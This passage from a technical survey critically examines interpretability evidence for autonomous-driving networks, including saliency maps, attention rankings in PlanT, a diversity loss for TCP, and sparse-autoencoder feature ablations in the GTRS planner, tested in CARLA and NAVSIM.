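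The trees also bypass the front end, since they connect a neuron to the car's position on the road and not to anything in the image. The front end has about 103,000 weights, based on the layer sizes that Wang and colleagues list, and what those weights do remains unexplained.

### Whether attention stays on the road

According to AIhub, Hasani also claimed in 2020 that saliency maps show the networks focusing on the curbside and the horizon, and that this is unique among AI systems. One way to check this is with similar networks that Farsang and colleagues trained on human driving in summer and winter and tested in VISTA.

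Farsang and colleagues compared two kinds of synapse. The equation given earlier describes chemical synapses, which pull the receiving neuron towards a fixed target with a strength that the sender controls. Electrical synapses pull the receiving neuron towards the sender's value with constant strength, and the classic CT-RNN is shown to amount to a network of electrical synapses. They tested both kinds in the NCP layout and in fully connected networks. Their 19-neuron NCP has the same three layers as the one from 2020 but 444 synapses, so it isn't an exact copy.

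The saliency maps of the chemical NCP were bright on the road and its edges in summer, but only on the edges in winter. The maps of the electrical networks with the NCP layout also stayed on the road, while those of the fully connected networks highlighted irrelevant areas at the sides. This supports the idea that the layout helps, but not the idea that only one design produces this behaviour. The seasonal difference suggests that where a map is bright depends heavily on the scenery.

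VisualBackprop makes these maps by tracing the strongest activations in the deepest convolutional layer back to the image, so they describe only the front end and not the control neurons. A bright horizon means that the front end produces strong activations there, but it doesn't show whether the controller uses them to steer. Somebody could test this in the simulator by blurring the horizon and checking whether the car still keeps its lane.

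Farsang and colleagues also correlated each neuron's activity with the road's curvature and averaged the absolute values of the correlations. The table shows these averages and the share of 125 runs in which the car left the road when the camera images had strong noise.

| Network | Correlation, summer / winter | Left the road, summer / winter |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, NCP, 19 neurons | 0.66 / 0.64 | 11% / 1% |
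| Chemical, fully connected, 19 neurons | 0.66 / 0.70 | 18% / 2% |
| Electrical, NCP, 19 neurons | 0.65 / 0.63 | 20% / 8% |
| Electrical, NCP, 64 neurons | 0.57 / 0.52 | 5% / 3% |
| Electrical, fully connected, 64 neurons | 0.40 / 0.32 | 68% / 25% |

They treat a high correlation as a sign that a network is interpretable, which conflicts with Wang and colleagues' approach. If all 19 neurons were copies of the steering output, the average correlation would be almost perfect, but the information gap would be zero because no neuron would stand out from the others. A viewer could predict the steering from any neuron but would learn nothing about what each one does.

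Stable saliency maps didn't guarantee the safest driving either. The chemical NCP's maps changed least when Farsang and colleagues added noise, but under strong noise in summer it left the road in about 14 of the 125 runs, compared with about six for the electrical NCP with 64 neurons. The difference is small enough that it could be partly due to chance, but it gives no reason to replace driving tests with checks of map stability.

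## Drivers in simulated traffic: maps of attention and activation checked by driving

A driving simulator lets researchers change an agent's input or training, run it on the same routes again and score its driving. The scores can provide evidence about an overlay that researchers can't get by looking at it. For example, if a map supposedly picks out the one vehicle that matters, they can hide all the others from the agent and count the crashes.

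The usual measure in CARLA is the driving score,

$$DS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i P_i ,$$

where $R_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completes, and $P_i$ starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Material for PlanT*, list the multipliers as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that covers 90% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 90 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 38.

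A single number like this doesn't show why a drive went badly. A car that gets stuck halfway and a car that finishes after hitting a pedestrian both score 50. The score is also noisy. When Renz and colleagues trained their planner, PlanT, three times and tested each version three times, the standard deviation was 3.2 points between training runs and 3.0 between tests, so a gain of two or three points may be due to chance.

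### Rewarding feature maps for being different

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, changed the training of a CARLA driver to make its internal maps easier to read. They started from TCP, a network that receives one front camera image, the car's speed and navigation instructions. An encoder turns the image into a stack of feature maps (the grids that earlier chapters call channels). One branch predicts a path, which simple controllers convert into steering, throttle and brake. Another branch predicts those commands directly, and the car follows a weighted mix of the two.

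TCP learns by imitating an expert driver. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn kept that training and added a "diversity loss". For the activation $m^l_{ij}$ at position $(i,j)$ of map $l$, they first compute

$$\hat{s}^{\,l}_{ij} = \frac{\exp(m^l_{ij})}{\sum_{i',j'} \exp(m^l_{i'j'})} \cdot \frac{\bar f_l}{\max_c \bar f_c},$$

where $\bar f_l$ is the map's average activation. The first fraction rescales each map so that its values add up to 1, and the second shrinks maps that are weakly active overall. The loss is then

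$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{i,j} \max_l \hat{s}^{\,l}_{ij} .$$

Suppose there are two equally active maps on a grid of four positions. If both put all their weight on the same position, the maxima add up to 1. They also add up to 1 if both maps spread their weight evenly (4 × 0.25). If each map concentrates on a different position, the total is 2. Training lowers the loss, and because of the minus sign this raises the total, so the network does best with maps that are sharp and don't overlap. (The paper's text describes the loss as minimising the sum of the maxima, which contradicts its own formula. The formula fits the stated aim.)

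Nothing in this loss refers to pedestrians or traffic lights, so a map sharply active on a cloud lowers it as much as one sharply active on a cyclist. Only the imitation training can favour useful features.

EigenCAM displays the result by projecting the activations of the encoder's last layer onto eigenvectors, the main directions in which the activations vary. The calculation does not use the steering and braking commands, so a bright area shows only where the encoder responds strongly. Connecting that response to a command requires separate evidence.

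Mirzaie and Rosenhahn look for that connection in the correlation between the amount of saliency and the steering signal.

| Steering signal from | TCP | With diversity loss |
|---|---|---|
| Branch that predicts commands | −0.223 | +0.122 |
| Branch that predicts a path | −0.060 | +0.186 |

The paper takes the positive signs as evidence that the new network attends to relevant cues. But steering runs from −1 on one side to 1 on the other, so if the saliency figure is the map's total brightness, the sign shows only whether the map is brighter in left or right turns. The strength of the relationship is more informative, and it is low throughout. In the path branch, the new maps account for 3.5% of the variation in steering, up from 0.4%. In the command branch, they account for 1.5%, down from 5.0%, although the paper's text describes this as a threefold improvement.

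The paper's significance scores imply about 1,000 frames per network, with each frame counted as independent. If those frames came from continuous drives, the scores overstate the evidence. The paper reports no correlation with braking, which matters more than steering for most of the infractions at issue.

### Whether clearer maps mean fewer infractions

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's main claim about safety is that interpretability "correlates with reducing infractions". To measure interpretability, they compared the bright part of each map with boxes drawn around pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. In four CARLA towns, the bright area covered 6% to 9% of the boxed area for TCP and 27% to 33% for the new network.

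The new maps cover about four times as much of the boxes as TCP's, but the share of the bright area that fell inside the boxes stayed at 1% to 2% for both networks, so the new maps must be about four times as large. A map that lit up the whole picture would cover every box completely. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn reply that the network also uses features outside the boxes, and that the boxes are a small part of each image. Both points are reasonable, and the new maps overlap far more with the road (by 30% to 41% of the combined area of map and road, against 1% to 2% for TCP). Still, these numbers mostly show that the bright area grew and moved onto the road.

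The driving results are better. The table shows averages over five runs on the LAV test routes, and results on CARLA's public leaderboard, which uses secret routes. The infraction multiplier is the $P$ in the driving score, so higher is better.

| Test | Network | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAV routes | TCP | 53.10 | 88.39% | 0.60 |
| LAV routes | With diversity loss | 61.87 | 98.35% | 0.63 |
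| Leaderboard | TCP | 58.56 | 83.14% | 0.69 |
| Leaderboard | With diversity loss | 70.74 | 95.60% | 0.75 |

Most of the gain came from completing more of each route. On the LAV routes, completion rose by 11% and the infraction multiplier by only 5%. Adding the loss to another driving network, TransFuser, raised its driving score from 19.71 to 29.60, again with little change in the multiplier (0.56 to 0.58). On the leaderboard, the new network came fourth of 31 entries. It had the highest route completion of the top six, but four of the other five had better infraction multipliers.

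Infractions can also change for reasons unrelated to the network's perception. On the LAV routes, red-light violations fell from 0.04 to 0.01 per kilometre, but stop-sign violations rose from 0.09 to 0.14. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute the rise to speed. CARLA counts a stop only if the car slows to 2 m/s inside a marked zone, and the hesitant TCP car did this more often by accident. This explanation is plausible, but it also casts doubt on the favourable results, because a change in driving style could lower an infraction count without any improvement in the maps.

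The larger problem is that they scored the maps of only two networks, TCP and TCP with the diversity loss. One of them had both the higher map scores and the higher driving score, but any two points lie on a line, so this can't establish a correlation. They did not report map scores for the TransFuser version.

They could have run a better test with networks they had already trained. To choose the strength of the diversity loss, they tried six settings, from 0.000005 to 0.5. In order of increasing strength, the driving scores were 52.65, 60.42, 44.01, 48.22, 55.58 and 42.87. Four of the six are below TCP's 53.10, one of them only slightly. Scoring the maps of all six networks would have shown whether the networks that drove better also had better maps. If strong settings produced very distinct maps and poor driving, that would be evidence against the claim.

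The loss could also improve driving without making the maps show more accurately what the decisions depend on. Penalising redundant features may help a network learn more from the same recordings, as other kinds of regularisation do. The car may then get stuck less often than the cars in the earlier chapter that stay stopped, and the maps may look different as a side effect. To test the maps, somebody would have to drive the routes again with the bright areas covered, and then with dark areas of the same size covered for comparison.

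Even the size of the driving gain is somewhat uncertain. The original TCP paper reports a leaderboard score of 69, but Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's copy of TCP reached 58.56 and another team's reached 48. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn also chose the strength of the loss on the LAV routes, which favours the new network there. The leaderboard routes are secret, so that result doesn't have this problem.

### Letting an expert drive on the planner's attention

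*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) did use driving to check what its overlay highlights. The planner's input is a list of objects instead of an image. Each vehicle within 30 metres has one entry of six numbers for its position, orientation, length, width and speed. The next two stretches of the route have similar entries. In the main experiments, these numbers come straight from the simulator. The planner returns four points that the car should pass through next.

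PlanT is a transformer, a network that repeatedly updates each entry with a weighted average of information from all the entries. The weights are called attention. An extra entry, which stands for no object, gathers the information that the planner uses to compute its path. Renz and colleagues score the relevance of vehicle $i$ by adding up the attention from this extra entry to the vehicle:

$$r_i = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} \alpha^{(l,h)}_i ,$$

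where $l$ runs over the layers and $h$ over the "heads", which are parallel sets of weights within a layer. The largest version of PlanT has eight layers with eight heads each, so every score is a sum of 64 weights. A display can then draw a red box around the vehicle with the highest score.

A high attention weight doesn't guarantee a large effect. The values it multiplies may be close to zero, or later layers may not use the result. After the first layer, a vehicle's entry also contains information about other vehicles, so attention to that entry isn't only attention to that vehicle.

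The check uses the rule-based expert that PlanT learned to imitate. The expert predicts where every vehicle will be and brakes if it foresees a collision. At each step, Renz and colleagues run PlanT without carrying out its plan, find the vehicle with the highest relevance score, and hide all the others from the expert, which then drives. They divide the expert's driving score by its score with no vehicles hidden, and call the result the relative filtered driving score.

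| How the visible vehicle is chosen | Relative score |
|---|---|
| Nearest vehicle | 29.13 ± 0.54 |
| PlanCNN, by removing one vehicle at a time | 82.83 ± 6.79 |
| PlanT, by attention | 96.82 ± 2.12 |

PlanCNN is a comparison planner that receives the same information as a top-down image. Its ranking comes from deleting each vehicle in turn and measuring how far the planned path moves.

An expert that saw only one vehicle at a time, chosen by PlanT's attention, drove almost as well as one that saw them all. Choosing that vehicle isn't trivial. The expert scored low when it saw only the nearest vehicle, which is often behind the car or driving away from it. In one published example, two nearby vehicles are pulling away quickly, and PlanT gives the most attention to a slower one beyond them, which the car would hit if it didn't brake.

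The comparison with PlanCNN is less clear because it changes both the planner and the ranking method. Attention may be a better guide than deletion, or PlanT may be the better planner. Ranking PlanT's vehicles by deletion would have distinguished between these explanations. A stronger simple baseline would also help, such as choosing the vehicle that the car would reach soonest at current speeds.

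The check supports the claim that, over whole routes, PlanT's attention ranking usually picks out a vehicle that the expert needs to know about. It is much weaker evidence about any single decision, because a wrong choice lowers the score only if it leads to a collision or a blockage. On an open stretch of road, where the expert doesn't need to brake for anyone, a wrong choice doesn't affect the score. Renz and colleagues also show failures, including one where the highest attention is on a vehicle close behind the car while the relevant vehicle is elsewhere. A viewer can't tell from the relative score whether the red box in a given frame marks one of these failures.

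A vehicle that affects the expert's driving may have little effect on PlanT's path. The two drive differently, and PlanT scored higher in normal driving (81.36 against 76.91), partly because it waits further back from a junction before entering. To find out whether a vehicle made PlanT brake in a given frame, a researcher can delete that vehicle from PlanT's input list, run the planner again and compare the two paths. This takes a few milliseconds and needs no image editing.

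### Moving the roadworks

In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) edited the object list in this way for an improved version of the planner. They point out that the original ignored pedestrians and stop signs. Pedestrians weren't in its input, so an attention overlay on the rendered frame could show a person in the road whom the planner could not detect. This problem wasn't visible in the relative score of 96.82, because cars in the older CARLA tests drove so slowly that pedestrians hardly mattered.

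PlanT 2.0 includes pedestrians, fixed obstacles, stop signs and traffic lights. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes, its driving score was 92.4, compared with 97.02 for the expert. Gerstenecker and colleagues then altered a scene in which roadworks block the car's lane. When they moved the roadworks to the opposite lane or to the side of the road, the planned path still swerved as if the roadworks were in front of the car. When they removed the cones but left the large warning sign, the path went straight at the sign.

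The planner had apparently learned to swerve when it detected cones, wherever they were. CARLA's roadworks always look much the same, so this shortcut works on the usual routes and doesn't lower the score. An attention map that was bright on the cones would look sensible in the original scene, and a viewer would have no reason to suspect that the cones' position mattered so little.

Another edit moved the car closer to the roadworks. The planned lane change was correct from a moderate distance, but from close up the path was no steeper and ran into the obstacle. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which the expert changes lanes in almost the same way every time.

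They judged these edits by the planned paths and didn't score new drives, so the edits show that the shortcuts exist but not how many crashes they cause. Other results suggest that the planner depends heavily on familiar surroundings. On CARLA's long validation routes, it scored 28.6 on a scale adjusted for route length, compared with 61.55 for the expert. Its score fell to 13.4 when they left the validation town out of the training data, though some of that fall may be due to less varied training data.

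### Generating frames that make the agent brake

To edit a scene, researchers need some idea of what to change. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) instead use a second network to generate frames that put the agent in a chosen state, such as favoring braking, and then look at what the frames contain.

They train this generator on 10,000 frames from the agent's own episodes. It learns to compress each frame into 100 numbers and redraw it, with extra weight on the areas where the agent's output is most sensitive. The agent's response to the redrawn frame also has to match its response to the original. To produce a new frame, they start from random numbers $x$ and adjust them to minimise

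$$E(x) = T\bigl(\pi(g(x))\bigr) + \alpha R(x).$$

Here $g$ draws the frame, $\pi$ is the agent's response, and $R$ keeps $x$ close to the values seen in training. The researcher chooses $T$. To find frames that call for braking, they make $T$ low when the agent strongly favours the brake. To find frames that the agent treats as dangerous, they make $T$ low when the agent expects little future reward.

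Rupprecht and colleagues tried this in a driving simulator they built, with an agent trained to drive fast and avoid pedestrians. Most of the frames generated for braking contained cars or people. One of the three published examples showed an empty road, which they interpret as a sign that the agent tends to brake for no reason.

This is weak evidence. The paper doesn't report the agent braking on an empty road while driving. Each generated input also consists of eight successive frames, with depth and greyscale images as well as a coloured map of object types. The published picture shows only the object map from the first frame, so a pedestrian could be in one of the other seven. The generated frames aren't always faithful. In the Atari game Q*bert, an agent that saw only redrawn frames scored 31 instead of 64, although in Pong it did as well as before.

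The other finding has better support. Rupprecht and colleagues trained an agent among "reasonable pedestrians", who cross only at traffic lights or when no car is coming. They then generated 16 frames in which this agent expected low reward. The frames contained other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person. They suspected that the agent had not learned that hitting people is bad, so they tested it in a second environment, where pedestrians looked at their phones and stepped out in front of cars, and the agent ran them over.

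The missing pedestrians could have had another cause. If the generator learned only from drives among careful pedestrians, it saw few or no examples of a person just in front of the car, and might have been unable to draw one regardless of how the agent would have responded. Running the agent in the second environment was therefore essential. That test confirmed the dangerous behaviour, though the paper gives no count of collisions and no comparison with an agent trained among careless pedestrians. The test also doesn't prove that the agent was indifferent to people, because braking late or misjudging the braking would also end in collisions.

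### Larger driving models

Rankings like PlanT's are harder to obtain for vision-language-action models because they receive images and often choose their paths partly at random. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, tested Alpamayo 1, an earlier version of the NVIDIA model that failed to brake for obstacles. In 210 frames from recorded drives in Boston and Singapore, they used an image generator to paint out one object at a time and measured how far the average planned path moved.

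Removing a red light moved the path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 for a green one, which makes sense. But in one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. Repeating the test with different random seeds also changed the rankings a lot. Only 39.7% of the objects in a scene's top three stayed there, and only 14.6% kept exactly the same rank.

Panda and colleagues conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object. Random variation in the planned paths could produce the same instability if several objects have similarly small effects. In either case, an overlay that highlights the most important object could highlight a different one from one run to the next. The test was also open loop, and the model received only one still image from the front camera, with the other cameras blanked.

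*Commit2Drive* (2026) scores several of these models in closed loop on the 220 Bench2Drive routes. It also tests the effect of changing their driving decisions, but not the activations behind them, and runs these tests on recorded frames and saved logs instead of new drives.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) came closer to the ideal test with robot arms. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, they report that changing a model's internal activations while the robot was acting altered its behaviour without retraining, both in simulation and on a physical arm. The tests were closed-loop, so the effect had to persist despite the model's own corrections.

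For cars, the obstacle tests on Alpamayo-1.5 described earlier come close. But the closed-loop drives that ended without collisions used the obstacle's true position, so they don't test whether the position decoded from the model's activations is accurate enough for a moving car to avoid the obstacle.

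## Features inside the GTRS driving planner: active is not the same as used

The attention scores and feature maps in the last chapter show where a driving network responds, but usually not what it responds to. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split the activations of a planner called GTRS into features they could try to name. They also estimated how much each feature contributed to the planner's choice of path, and found that the most active features were often not the ones that contributed most.

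### Choosing among thousands of paths

GTRS, the planner described in *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), scores thousands of candidate paths and picks the best one. The candidates include a fixed list of 8,192 paths and 100 more that a second network adds to suit the current scene. For each path, the planner combines the path's shape with the camera images and the car's own motion into one vector of activations. Separate output layers, called heads, turn that vector into scores for criteria such as avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area, keeping to the lane, obeying traffic lights and making progress.

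Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained heads of this kind in *Hydra-MDP++*. They first simulated every path on their list in every recorded scene and scored it under each rule, using the recorded positions of roads and vehicles. Each head then learned to predict one of these scores from the planner's inputs. Another head learned to predict how closely a path matches the human driver's.

The rules come from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, define its current overall score, the EPDMS, as

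$$\text{EPDMS} = \prod_m s_m \times \frac{\sum_w c_w s_w}{\sum_w c_w}.$$

The product covers the strict rules on at-fault collisions, the drivable area, driving direction and traffic lights. The weighted average covers progress and time to collision (weight 5 each), and lane keeping and two measures of comfort (weight 2 each). A path that leaves the drivable area gets a total score of zero, unless the human driver left it too.

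While driving, the planner has only the heads' predictions. In *Hydra-MDP++*, it picks the path with the lowest cost

$$-\Bigl(k_{\text{im}} \log S_{\text{im}} + \sum_m k_m \log S_m + k_w \log \sum_w c_w S_w\Bigr),$$

where each $S$ is a predicted score, $S_{\text{im}}$ is the predicted match with human driving, and the $k$ values are adjustable weights. With a weight of 1, a collision score of 0.99 adds 0.01 to the cost and a score of 0.05 adds 3.0, so one very bad score usually rules a path out.

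### A small dictionary of features

Motzkus and Bernhard inserted their SAE just before the heads, which then received its reconstruction in place of the original vector. For a path with vector $x$, the SAE computes

$$z = \text{TopK}(E(x)), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz,$$

and training minimises the average of $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. The encoder $E$ gives every feature a value, TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero, and each column of $D$ is one feature's direction. If the encoder gives four features the values 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, and $k$ is 2, the reconstruction is 0.9 times the first direction plus 0.7 times the third. An extra training term raises the values of features that have been inactive for a long time, so that they don't drop out for good.

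Every path has its own vector and so its own feature activations. With 256 features, one frame produces more than two million activations. The statement "the car-ahead feature is active" is therefore incomplete without the path it refers to, and an overlay needs a label for the path it shows. Motzkus and Bernhard mostly show the path that the planner chose.

They trained SAEs of several sizes. For each TopK version, the table shows how much of the variation in the activations it reproduced, how strongly the best single feature correlated on average with the car's speed, acceleration and navigation command, and how the planner scored with the SAE in place.

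| Features (active at once) | Variation reproduced | Best single-feature correlation | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (16) | 96.5% | 0.71 | 0.485 |
| 128 (32) | 98.1% | 0.76 | 0.418 |
| 256 (64) | 99.5% | 0.85 | 0.497 |
| 1,024 (64) | 99.0% | 0.80 | 0.510 |
| 1,024 (128) | 99.2% | 0.76 | 0.552 |
| No SAE | | | 0.524 |

They preferred the version with 256 features, although SAEs for language models are usually far larger than the layer they describe. One reason is that NAVSIM contains many frames from the same drives, and some from the same places on different days, so the spare features in a large dictionary could end up identifying particular drives instead of things like "car ahead". The other is that larger dictionaries spread information about the car's own motion over more features, as the falling correlations show.

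The evidence for memorisation is weaker. Motzkus and Bernhard trained probes on the features and combined the results into one score, which is higher when the probes can read the car's motion and includes a penalty when they can identify the drive. The score fell only from 0.910 with 256 features to 0.903 with 1,024 (128 active), and they don't report the penalty separately. A different design, which builds each feature from typical training examples, scored only 0.444, and they suspect memorisation there too.

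Researchers use SAEs largely because networks seem to represent more features than they have units. If this layer has 256 units, the size the paper recommends, a dictionary of 256 entries is too small to give each feature its own entry. A quarter of the entries are also active at once, so some of them probably still mix several meanings.

The last column of the table matters for the ablation below because small reconstruction errors can apparently move the EPDMS by several hundredths in either direction. The SAE with 128 features reproduced the activations better than the one with 64, but the planner scored lower with it. The largest SAE raised the score above the original planner's with every feature still in place.

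### One scene, two rankings

The paper's single-scene example shows the camera image beside a view from above, with the human driver's path in green and the planner's in red. A bar chart compares the features' activations with their attributions, and four heat maps show which parts of the image the main features respond to. Features 191 and 170 respond to vehicles ahead, and feature 38 responds to a vehicle ahead on this type of road. Feature 162 responds to yellow road markings at left turns.

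Motzkus and Bernhard think features 191 and 170 may represent the same car at two moments, because the input image joins two time steps side by side. Li, Yao and colleagues describe a different input image, which joins the front view to cropped front-left and front-right views. If the tested planner used that version, the two features would differ by position in the image rather than by time.

The activations and attributions rank the features quite differently. To compute the attributions, Motzkus and Bernhard start with the chosen path's score and divide it among the activations at each layer, working backwards. (The CoinRun study used integrated gradients for a similar purpose.) Feature $i$ receives

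$$R_i = R \times \frac{w_i z_i}{w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots},$$

where $z_i$ is its activation, $w_i$ is its weight in the next step and $R$ is the amount to divide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three features have activations of 2.0, 0.5 and 1.5 and weights of 0.05, 0.8 and −0.1, and that the amount is 0.7. Their shares are 0.2, 0.8 and −0.3. The first feature is the most active, but the second receives four times as much credit.

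Feature 162 is like the third one. It was highly active, and the view from above shows the car could have turned left. But the planner chose to go straight, and the feature's attribution to that path was negative. Someone who saw only the activation might conclude the planner was preparing to turn.

Motzkus and Bernhard call the negative sign logical because going straight scored higher than turning. That doesn't fully explain the sign, since the straight path could have won with or without a feature lowering its score. They could check this by computing the attribution for a left-turning candidate in the same frame, where feature 162 should raise the score. Setting the feature to zero and comparing the two paths' scores would then show whether it affects the choice. They report neither test for this scene.

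### Why the heat maps can deceive

Motzkus and Bernhard also give several reasons to distrust their heat maps. A feature may describe the layout of the whole scene, the lighting, or the weather, none of which has a location to highlight. It may respond to the car's speed or navigation command, which aren't in the image. Some features in vision networks also mean "everywhere except the object", so their maps highlight the surroundings rather than the object that matters.

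The convolutional layers and very wide input image in GTRS tend to produce high attribution in the centre of the picture, whatever the feature responds to. On a straight road, the vehicle ahead is usually in the centre too, so this artefact could make a heat map seem to confirm the label "car ahead".

Removing an input avoids some of these problems. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera from iPad, another planner they studied, no feature's activation changed. They suggest that other planners trained on NAVSIM may not use the rear view either. Using it would do little to improve their scores, because *NAVSIM* (2024) explains that the benchmark doesn't penalize a planner when another vehicle hits its car from behind. But in *Driving on Registers* (2026), a different NAVSIM planner attended mainly to the rear camera as it crossed a junction, so the pattern may not be general.

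### Estimating an effect and measuring it

The single-scene attributions explain one path's score. To find out which features affect which heads across many scenes, Motzkus and Bernhard began with attribution patching, which applies the attribution formula from the first chapter to each head separately. For head $h$ with output $f_h$, the estimated effect of feature $i$ is the gradient $\partial f_h/\partial z_i$ times $z_i - \bar{z}_i$. They average the absolute value of this estimate over the data and give the result the sign of the average effect. The method is fast because a single backward calculation per head gives the gradients for all the features.

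Activation patching makes the change and measures the result:

$$I_{h,i} = \mathbb{E}_z\,\Bigl|\, f_h(z) - f_h\bigl(z^{(i \leftarrow \bar{z}_i)}\bigr) \Bigr|.$$

Here $z^{(i \leftarrow \bar{z}_i)}$ is the same set of activations with feature $i$ replaced by its average value. Each feature needs a separate run, so Motzkus and Bernhard tested only the features that attribution patching ranked highest (twice as many as they wanted to keep). The absolute value measures how strongly a feature affects a head, but not whether it raises or lowers the score.

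The two methods can disagree badly when a head is close to its maximum, like the fully applied brake in the first chapter. Suppose a head's last step uses an S-shaped curve to turn its input into a score between 0 and 1. An input of 5 gives a score of 0.993. Replacing a feature with its average would lower the input to −1 and the score to 0.269, a drop of 0.724. But attribution patching predicts a drop of only 0.040 because the curve is almost flat at 5, and a feature missed for this reason would never reach the second test.

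Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of attribution patching's error in language models comes from nonlinear steps after the patched activation, as in this example. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the two methods on a language model and found a weak match, with an $R^2$ of 0.27. The estimates may be better for GTRS because so little of the network lies between the SAE and the heads. Motzkus and Bernhard don't report how well the two methods agreed.

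### A car ahead and a traffic light

They then took a group of features that respond to a vehicle ahead and measured how much each one influenced each head, using the ten scenes in which that feature was most active. The features affected every head, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard single out feature 58. They think the planner has learned to connect a close vehicle ahead with traffic lights because such a vehicle often means a junction or a queue at a light.

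If the patching is right, feature 58 has an effect inside the model, because changing it changes the traffic-light score. Patching can't show whether a vehicle ahead is a good reason to change that score. According to *Hydra-MDP++*, the score drops to zero if the path crosses a crosswalk during a red light within the next four seconds. A stopped vehicle is useful evidence of a red light, and human drivers use it too, but the first car in the queue has no stopped vehicle ahead of it.

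The feature's name could also be wrong. Motzkus and Bernhard named it after the scenes that activate it most, and many of those probably contain traffic lights as well as vehicles. If feature 58 partly encodes the traffic light, its effect on the traffic-light head is less suspicious. Counterfactual scenes like those in the earlier red-light example would show whether the feature responds to vehicles, traffic lights or both, but the study doesn't include any.

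NAVSIM's scores are unlikely to reveal a bad shortcut of this kind. With the SAE in place, GTRS scored 0.9987 for traffic lights, so the score had almost no room to change. Motzkus and Bernhard note that the traffic-light head gives its highest score when the scene contains no traffic light. A high score means the planner detected no sign of a violation, so the lowest-scoring scenes are more informative than the highest-scoring ones. They suggest that future planners should score violations directly.

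When the researchers repeated the analysis on forward paths likely to hit the vehicle ahead, the "car ahead" features influenced the two collision-related heads much more than they did for the chosen paths. This supports the label better than the results for the chosen paths, which rarely come close to a collision.

### Removing features 177, 59 and 71

Finally, Motzkus and Bernhard set three features to zero in every scene and had the planner choose a path again. They scored the new paths with NAVSIM's rules rather than the planner's own heads.

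| Measure | With SAE | Three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

The edited planner also beat the original planner without an SAE, which scored 0.524, by 0.069. This comparison matters more than the one in the table, which gives a gain of 0.096, because inserting the SAE had already lowered the score. The gain over the untouched SAE that scored 0.552 is 0.041.

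It is unclear why these three features were the right ones to remove. Motzkus and Bernhard chose feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several heads, and 59 and 71 because they correlated closely with 177 and also influenced several heads. But a feature that detects danger should also lower several scores, and removing it would be a mistake. The paper doesn't say what any of the three responds to in a scene, so the only evidence that they were harmful is that the score improved when they were removed.

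The paper says only that the scores come from the "NAVSIM evaluation dataset". It doesn't state whether the three features were chosen on separate drives, or how many other sets of features were tried. There are about 2.8 million ways to choose three features from 256, and some would raise the score on any given test set by luck.

The paper reports no ablation of randomly chosen features either, so we can't tell how unusual a gain of 0.096 is. The scores of the five SAEs in the earlier table differ by up to 0.134 with no features removed, so some random ablations might also change the score a lot. Removing many random sets of three features, matched for how active they usually are, would settle this with fairly little compute.

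Testing each feature alone would also help. The patching step replaced features one at a time with their averages, while the final edit set three to zero together. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) cautions that accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee an accurate estimate of the effect of changing several at once. This matters especially for features that correlate as closely as these.

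Some of the improvement may come from undoing damage done by the SAE. With the SAE, the planner scored 0.746 for staying on the drivable area, and the ablation raised this to 0.875. The single GTRS models that Li, Yao and colleagues tested scored at least 0.888. The comparison is rough because the tests evidently differ. Those models' overall scores were 0.417 to 0.453, well below the 0.524 that Motzkus and Bernhard report for the planner without an SAE. Motzkus and Bernhard don't give that planner's drivable-area score, which would show how much damage the SAE did.

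A more cautious planner can also score better without understanding the scene any better, because the EPDMS penalizes lost progress only lightly. A fall of 0.1 in progress lowers the weighted average by 0.031, while leaving the drivable area reduces the score for that scene to zero. *Driving on Registers* shows that changing a planner's scoring weights can produce much shorter, less aggressive paths, and describes these as better suited to NAVSIM's unfamiliar scenes. Motzkus and Bernhard could have changed the weights of the original GTRS until its progress also fell to 0.538. If its EPDMS then rose to about 0.59, adjusting a few weights would have worked as well as removing the features.

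### Four seconds without feedback

NAVSIM is an open-loop benchmark, as Motzkus and Bernhard say in their introduction, so it doesn't test the "improved closed-loop behavior" they describe as the aim of such edits. The planner receives the sensor data once and commits to a four-second path. It gets no new images along the way, so it can't correct a mistake or make it worse. A simple model of the car follows the path while the software checks for collisions and other violations.

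In the original version, the other vehicles also repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, so *NAVSIM* calls the simulation non-reactive. Cao and colleagues introduced a version in which other vehicles react by simple rules, though pedestrians still don't. It also adds a second stage, in which the planner starts again from computer-generated views near where its first path might have ended. NVIDIA (2025) calls this "semi-reactive" because the car's plan is still fixed at the start.

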